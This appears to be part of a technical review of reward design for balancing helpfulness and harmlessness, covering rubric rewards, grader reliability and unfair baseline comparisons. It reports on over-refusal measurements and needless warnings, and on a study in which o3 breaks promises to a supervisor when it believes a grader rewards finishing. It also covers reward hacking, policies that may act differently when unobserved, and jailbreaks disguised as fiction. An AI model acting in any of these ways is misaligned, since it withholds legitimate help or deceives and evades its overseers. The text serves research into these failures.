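### Rubrics in the Kimi models

Outside safety, developers now use written criteria to train models on many tasks that no program can check. Often each prompt has its own rubric, and a language model scores the response on every criterion. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reward is then a weighted sum of these scores.

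The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a looser version for its open Kimi models. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model acts as its own critic. It writes several responses to a prompt and ranks them by comparing pairs against three sets of rubrics:

- Core rubrics describe the company's general values. They cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
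- Prescriptive rubrics ban two tricks that could win over a critic, namely opening with a compliment and explaining why the response is good.
- Human-written rubrics cover particular kinds of request.

Developers can make some rubrics mandatory, but otherwise the critic determines how much each one counts. Developers therefore have less control over the balance than they have with rule-based rewards, where every weight is a number they can inspect. To keep the critic reliable, Moonshot continues to train it during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

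Moonshot lists safety among the qualities that this reward should encourage, but none of the published core or prescriptive rubrics mentions harm. Safety has its own procedure. One model rewrites dangerous prompts as jailbreaks, for example by disguising them as fiction. The model in training responds, and a judge uses a task-specific rubric to give a pass or fail based on whether the attack succeeded. A bare refusal passes as easily as one that offers a useful alternative, so this label does nothing by itself to discourage over-refusal.

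The K2 rubrics penalise hedging such as "this may not be accurate" and favour a single clear recommendation. Moonshot acknowledges that the model may therefore sound too certain when the facts are unclear, a side effect that matters for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asked whether two cleaning products were safe to mix, a critic following these rubrics might prefer a confident wrong answer to one that admitted doubt.

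Moonshot extended the method to agents. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes reward models that grade coding, search and document creation as well as chat, supplementing any results that a program can check. The values it names include helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail, attractive results and strict instruction following, but not safety. Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics for different contexts, so that the policy can't learn to exploit just one.

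### When the rubric or the grader is wrong

OpenAI's researchers wrote their propositions by hand and tested the grader on each one. This manual work becomes impractical when every prompt needs its own rubric, so developers often have a language model write the rubrics. RM-R1, for example, writes its own.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests how reliable model-written rubrics are, using 169 tasks where the honest response is to say that the available evidence can't settle the question. A strong model then tries to write a dishonest answer that the rubric scores higher than an honest one. It succeeded against 8% to 15% of rubrics written by the most capable models and 26% of those written by small ones. These tasks concern honesty, but rubrics could fail on safety in a similar way. If the rubric for a dangerous request covered only accuracy and completeness, the most harmful answer would get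 the highest score.

Long rubrics can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a rubric for the question about mould has 20 equally weighted criteria, four of them about safety. A response that recommends bleach without mentioning toxic gas could fail only one criterion and score 95%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses policies that learn to collect points in this way. It uses a language model to merge 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broad ones, each with the combined weight of its parts and a single yes-or-no verdict. If the four safety criteria were merged into one, the same response would fail it and score 80%.

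Mu and colleagues found that broad criteria are harder to grade than specific ones. "Contains a short apology" is easy to check, but to grade "a user could follow this advice safely," the model needs, for example, enough knowledge of chlorine gas to detect that a warning about it is missing.

A developer can train the grader to apply rubrics more reliably. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each response on every criterion, and a smaller grader is rewarded for matching the median of their scores before it is used to train a policy. Taking the median removes mistakes that only one model makes, but keeps those that most of them share. If most of the frontier models treated a harmless question about killing a Python process as dangerous, the grader would learn to do the same and pass the error on to the policy.

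## How fair are the comparisons with single-preference RLHF?

To show that a new method balances helpfulness and harmlessness better than single-preference RLHF, a study should train both methods from the same starting model, on the same prompts and responses, and tune them equally well. Few studies do all of this. The table describes the study designs behind seven of the main results.

| Method | Compared with | Same data? | Model size | Who judged | Over-refusal measured? |
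|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | PPO on one overall preference; seven fixed weights | Same responses, but different labels for the overall preference | 7B | GPT-4 | No |
| GAPO | PPO on helpfulness or safety alone; Safe RLHF; other multi-objective methods | Yes | 7B | The training reward and cost models; GPT-4o | No |
| MODPO | Weighted-sum reinforcement learning; two ways of combining DPO | Yes | 7B | Reward models; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No |
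| MAESTRO | Other multi-objective methods | Yes | 7B | The training reward models; other reward models | Noted in examples, not counted |
| Rule-based rewards | Helpfulness data alone; human safety ratings | Same safety prompts, different responses and labels | About GPT-4's size, and smaller | The research team; three automated graders | Yes, on XSTest and other safe prompts |
| Safe-completions | Refusal training | Yes, apart from the safety training | Undisclosed, set up like o4-mini | Outside reviewers; automated graders | Partly, through helpfulness on safe prompts |
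| CLoud | Scalar reward models | Same preferences, plus written critiques | 8B and 70B | Benchmark labels; Llama 3.1 405B | Only within a combined safety score |

Only two of the seven include a policy trained by single-preference RLHF. Dai and colleagues trained one on overall preferences, and Mu and colleagues trained one on helpfulness data plus safety data in which each response had a single overall rating from 1 to 7. The scalar reward models compared with CLoud also learned from single preferences, but Ankner and colleagues used them only to score and select responses, not to train a policy.

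### Missing baselines

Paunova surveyed 47 methods and concluded that multi-objective ones consistently outperform single-objective ones when goals conflict. But the survey reports no experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness in which both kinds of method were trained under the same conditions. It also lists different main benchmarks for different methods, so readers can't use the results to rank the methods.

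Papers often compare multi-objective methods mainly with each other. *OrthAlign* (2025), which tries to keep the updates for different goals from interfering, compares its method with six others, most of which train for several goals or merge separately trained models. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines policies during generation and compares this approach with Rewarded Soups, weighted-sum reinforcement learning and MODPO. Such comparisons help developers choose among multi-objective methods, but single-preference RLHF might do as well as any of them.

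Li and colleagues included policies trained on one reward, but each reward covered only helpfulness or only safety. A policy trained for only one of these goals is easy to beat at balancing both.

A baseline with one reward model for both goals can be trained on pooled labels, as in the experiments by Tanwar and Atanasova, or on overall preferences, as in those by Dai and colleagues. A method that beats one of these baselines may not beat the other.

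Single-preference RLHF also has settings that shift a model towards safety or helpfulness. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts that called for a refusal to prompts that called for an answer, and found a clear trade-off between unsafe responses and over-refusal. They used rule-based rewards, but a developer could vary the same ratio in single-preference RLHF. A single run therefore shows only one of the trade-offs this baseline can reach, and comparisons with it are open to the same objection as comparisons with poorly tuned fixed weights.

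### Better labels or a better algorithm?

Separate labels carry more information than an overall preference. An overall preference between two responses has two possible values. Safe RLHF's annotators ranked the two responses by helpfulness and by harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or harmful. If both are safe or both are harmful, either can rank as less harmful, which gives four combinations of safety labels and harmlessness ranking. If only one is safe, the labels determine the harmlessness ranking, which gives two more. Each of these six can occur with either helpfulness ranking, so there are twelve possible answers.

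Researchers can separate the effect of the labels from that of the algorithm by converting the detailed labels into a single preference for each pair of responses. For example, they could mark the safe response as preferred when only one is safe, and the more helpful response otherwise. If RLHF with a reward model trained on these preferences did as well as Safe RLHF, the extra algorithm would be unnecessary.

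The DPO experiments by Vári-Kakas and colleagues come close to such a test. Training on a single preference computed from the sum of the four ratings did nearly as well as keeping the goals separate and weighting them equally. Harmlessness was not one of the goals.

Paunova's survey also describes a larger gain from separate labels. Paunova's own method, which learned from a separate judgment of each aspect of a response, scored 73.8% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Standard RLHF scored 41.2%. The survey attributes 54% of the improvement, or about 18 of the 33 points, to splitting the reward, so the rest came from other changes.

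Labelling cost also affects whether a comparison is fair. Paunova estimates that separate judgments cost two to three times as much as overall ones, so the money for separate labels on 10,000 pairs could buy overall labels on 20,000 to 30,000. Comparing the methods on the same 10,000 pairs holds the responses constant but gives the multi-objective method a larger labelling budget.

Mu and colleagues tried to match the amount of human labelling. Their rules needed 518 hand-labelled responses, so they trained another policy on human safety ratings for only 518 responses. That policy was slightly less safe than the one trained with rules and refused safe requests slightly more often. They warn that the comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

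### Judges related to the reward

Part of GAPO's evaluation uses the reward model itself as the judge, and CLoud uses a model that supplied the reward model's training labels. In both cases, responses that exploit the reward model's errors can look better than they are.

Mu and colleagues' tests on real but unsafe requests show how much the choice of judge can matter. Three automated graders scored the same policies, with these percentages of safe responses:

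| Grader | Helpfulness data only | With rules | With human safety labels | Gain from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule grader | 69.3 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 26.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 73.7 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 22.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.7 | 95.2 | 98.8 | 9.5 |

The rule grader supplied the training reward, and the moderation model helped select prompts and filter training examples. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, was not used in training, and the gain from the rules measured with it was only about a third of the gain measured with the rule grader. Human labels scored three to four points higher than the rules with all three graders, so the ranking of the policies is more reliable than the size of the gain.

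Using a judge related to the new method does not always exaggerate its lead. When the research team judged responses by hand, the policy trained on rules led the one trained on human labels by 5.4 points on the combined F1 score. The lead was 3.3 points when the rule grader scored responses to a different set of prompts. The hand judgments were blind, but the people who made them had developed the method and knew its policy well.

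The reward models used as judges can also be weak. Lee and colleagues trained and scored MAESTRO with helpfulness and harmlessness reward models built on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, while the policy had 7 billion. They also limited responses to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). A ranking of methods under these conditions may not hold for longer answers or with a stronger reward model as the judge.

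### Over-optimising several rewards

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studied over-optimisation in composite rewards, which add the scores of several reward models. It found that each reward model has its own point beyond which a higher score means worse quality, and that these points interact.

An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a policy can keep adding warnings to an answer. Every warning after the second is useless but still raises the harmlessness score by 1.0. It also raises the helpfulness score by 0.5, because the helpfulness model scores longer answers higher. If each warning adds 1.2 to the KL penalty, neither reward alone would make a third warning worthwhile. Together they add 1.5, which exceeds the penalty, so the policy keeps adding warnings.

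The opposite can happen when the reward models disagree. A needless refusal may gain a point for harmlessness but lose two for helpfulness, so the helpfulness reward keeps the policy from exploiting the harmlessness reward. Using several reward models can therefore reduce or worsen over-optimisation, depending partly on whether they make the same errors.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* notes that higher rewards alone are not a complete argument for a new RLHF method. A fairer test also compares policies with the same KL divergence from the starting model. Zhou and colleagues did this for MODPO and found that its advantage over weighted-sum reinforcement learning did not come from a larger divergence. However, their plots leave out results that were not on any Pareto front, so readers can't see how often a particular weighting failed.

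### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A capable policy may form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, rather than just finding a reward model's mistakes by chance. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking policy behaves exactly like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by changing the policy's beliefs:

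1. Write thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the policy on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks. The more their behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the policy is.

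The documents described only preferences, never how an AI responded to them, so the policy could not copy the behaviour. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

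| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Told that the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. Across 14 programming tests, the late version also sided more with the grader on neutral questions of coding style. Its choices between other authorities changed little, so training had not just made it more responsive to documents in general.

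Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. An open model that other researchers had trained to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The results from Højmark and colleagues affect how much we can conclude from a safety score, although they did not test helpfulness against harmlessness, or one reward against several. If a policy refuses a dangerous request because it expects a grader to reward the refusal, it may do well in any test that resembles its training and behave differently when it believes no one is grading. Both single-preference and multi-objective RLHF could produce such a policy, and a critique-based reward model is a grader too. A comparison that relies on tests resembling training could therefore miss a difference between the two methods.

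### Refusals that count as safety

Many harmlessness tests contain only dangerous requests. A policy that refused everything would get a perfect score on AdvBench, which OrthAlign and several other studies use. The first human-label policy that Mu and colleagues trained refused every safe request and had a perfect safety score.

Measuring helpfulness does not always reveal unnecessary refusals. Safe RLHF's evaluation prompts came from 14 categories of harm, public safety datasets and attacks on earlier versions of the policy, so its helpfulness ratings are weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary questions. Li and colleagues tested GAPO on harmless AlpacaEval requests, but that test, like MORA's, would hardly detect a policy that refused only questions containing an alarming word.

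A helpfulness score that leaves out unsafe responses can also favor the less safe model. Yuan and colleagues averaged their automated graders' helpfulness scores, which ranged from 1 to 4, only over responses the graders considered safe. Suppose two models each score 4 on six easy prompts. On four harder ones, the first gives cautious advice that scores 2, while the second gives unsafe answers. The first model averages 3.2 and the second averages 4.0, because its unsafe answers aren't counted. The two models in Yuan and colleagues' controlled experiment had similar safety rates, so this probably made little difference there, but the score would be misleading on its own.

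XSTest and OR-Bench fill part of the gap. XSTest also includes unsafe prompts, so researchers can check whether a policy distinguishes them from safe ones or has just become more willing to answer everything.

A policy that does well on XSTest may still refuse many safe requests from real users. The results from Mu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the gap. Their policy trained on human safety labels refused about 9 of the 198 XSTest prompts they used, and about 43 of the 283 safe requests in the hand evaluation. If all 198 XSTest prompts were among the 283, it refused about 34 of the other 85, or 40%, which came from real users. By the same estimate, the policy trained with rules refused about 9% of them. The two policies differed by 4 percentage points on XSTest and by about 31 on requests from real users.

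The two evaluations sampled responses separately, so these figures are not exact. They still suggest that a study should test over-refusal on real safe requests as well as on prompts researchers wrote to test it.

### Comparisons of many methods in one set-up

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) had no method of their own to promote, so they had less reason to tune one method more carefully than another. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, they compared PPO, DPO and two related methods, ORPO and KTO, on factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. They used prompts both similar to and different from the training data, and checked their language model judge against human judgments. PPO and DPO were the safest, DPO and KTO were the most accurate, and PPO best balanced conciseness with proactivity.

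None of the four methods is multi-objective, and none did best on everything, so the choice of training algorithm alone can shift the balance between goals. A study that compares multi-objective PPO with single-preference DPO would mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of using multiple objectives.

The larger comparisons that include multi-objective methods come from teams evaluating their own methods. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes MAH-DPO, a form of DPO with a separate output head for each goal. It compares MAH-DPO with other methods, including PPO on an equally weighted sum of three rewards. Higher scores are better, and the totals are simple sums.

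| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 1.07 |
| Averaged DPO policies | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 1.15 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 1.20 |
| PPO on the weighted sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 1.11 |
| MAH-DPO | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 1.26 |

PPO improved helpfulness the most but made the model less honest and less truthful than before training. The paper concludes that keeping information about each goal separate works better than optimising one combined reward. But PPO was trained to maximise a sum of the same three goals, and its total score is still lower than that of all three DPO methods. The training sum is not identical to that total, because normalising the rewards changes their proportions. Even so, the result may reflect poor tuning or over-optimisation more than a flaw in weighted sums. It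 also shows that keeping separate rewards does not by itself protect every goal.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) compares its own method with several others on one task with two rewards. It also counts how often a policy's language collapses, which average scores can hide. Language collapsed in more than 30% of responses for every method except MODPO and the paper's own. The paper attributes this to weighted sums of rewards, which it says teach the policy conflicting patterns. But weighted sums can't be the whole explanation, because language also collapsed in 31.3% of responses for Rewarded Soups, which trains each policy on a single reward and averages the policies afterwards.

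The paper's hypervolumes are not strictly comparable either. They cover five weightings for MODPO and weighted-sum reinforcement learning, but eleven for the other methods. Adding a point can enlarge a hypervolume but never shrink it, so the two methods with five weightings are at a disadvantage.

A method's rank can depend on who ran it. Lee and colleagues tried to include MO-ODPO, which trains one policy for many weightings with a form of DPO. They searched over several settings, but their policies responded almost identically at every weighting. MO-ODPO's developers had reported a wide front with a larger model and longer training, and Lee and colleagues attributed the failure to their own set-up. They also found that the front from Bone Soups collapsed at the setting its developers recommended, so they used a different one.

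### A matched experiment

To find out whether multi-objective RLHF or critiques improve the balance, researchers could train five kinds of policy from the same starting model, on the same prompts and responses:

| Reward | Labels | Form of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | One overall preference | Scalar |
| B | One preference computed from separate labels by a fixed rule | Scalar |
| C | Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness | Scalar |
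| D | One overall preference | Critique-based |
| E | Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness | Critique-based |

One group of annotators should give the overall labels and another the separate labels, so that answering one question does not influence the other. The scalar reward models should start from a model fine-tuned on the same critiques as the critique-based models, which would otherwise have more data to learn from. All five should use the same training algorithm and be tuned with equal effort.

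Each kind of policy needs several runs to trace a Pareto front. Researchers can vary the weights on the two goals for C and E, and the mix of training prompts for the others. They should also try the same mixes for C and E. Comparing policies at several levels of KL divergence would show whether one kind starts to over-optimise earlier.

The judges should be people who don't know which policy wrote a response, supported by models unrelated to the reward models. They should measure harm on dangerous requests, helpfulness on ordinary ones, and over-refusal on XSTest, OR-Bench and real safe requests. XSTest alone would be too small, because researchers would need about 1,060 safe prompts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8% at the 5% significance level.

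With five settings and three random seeds for each kind of policy, the experiment would need 75 training runs. Lee and colleagues' separate PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 9 GPU hours each, so 75 runs would take about 700 GPU hours. Writing critiques, training the reward models and paying annotators would add to this, but a university laboratory could still run the experiment.

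The comparisons would then separate the possible causes. If B did better than A at the same level of harm, the gain would come from clearer labels. If C did better than B, the gain would come from keeping the rewards separate during training. If D did better than A, the gain would come from the critiques. E would test whether critiques still help once the goals have separate scores.
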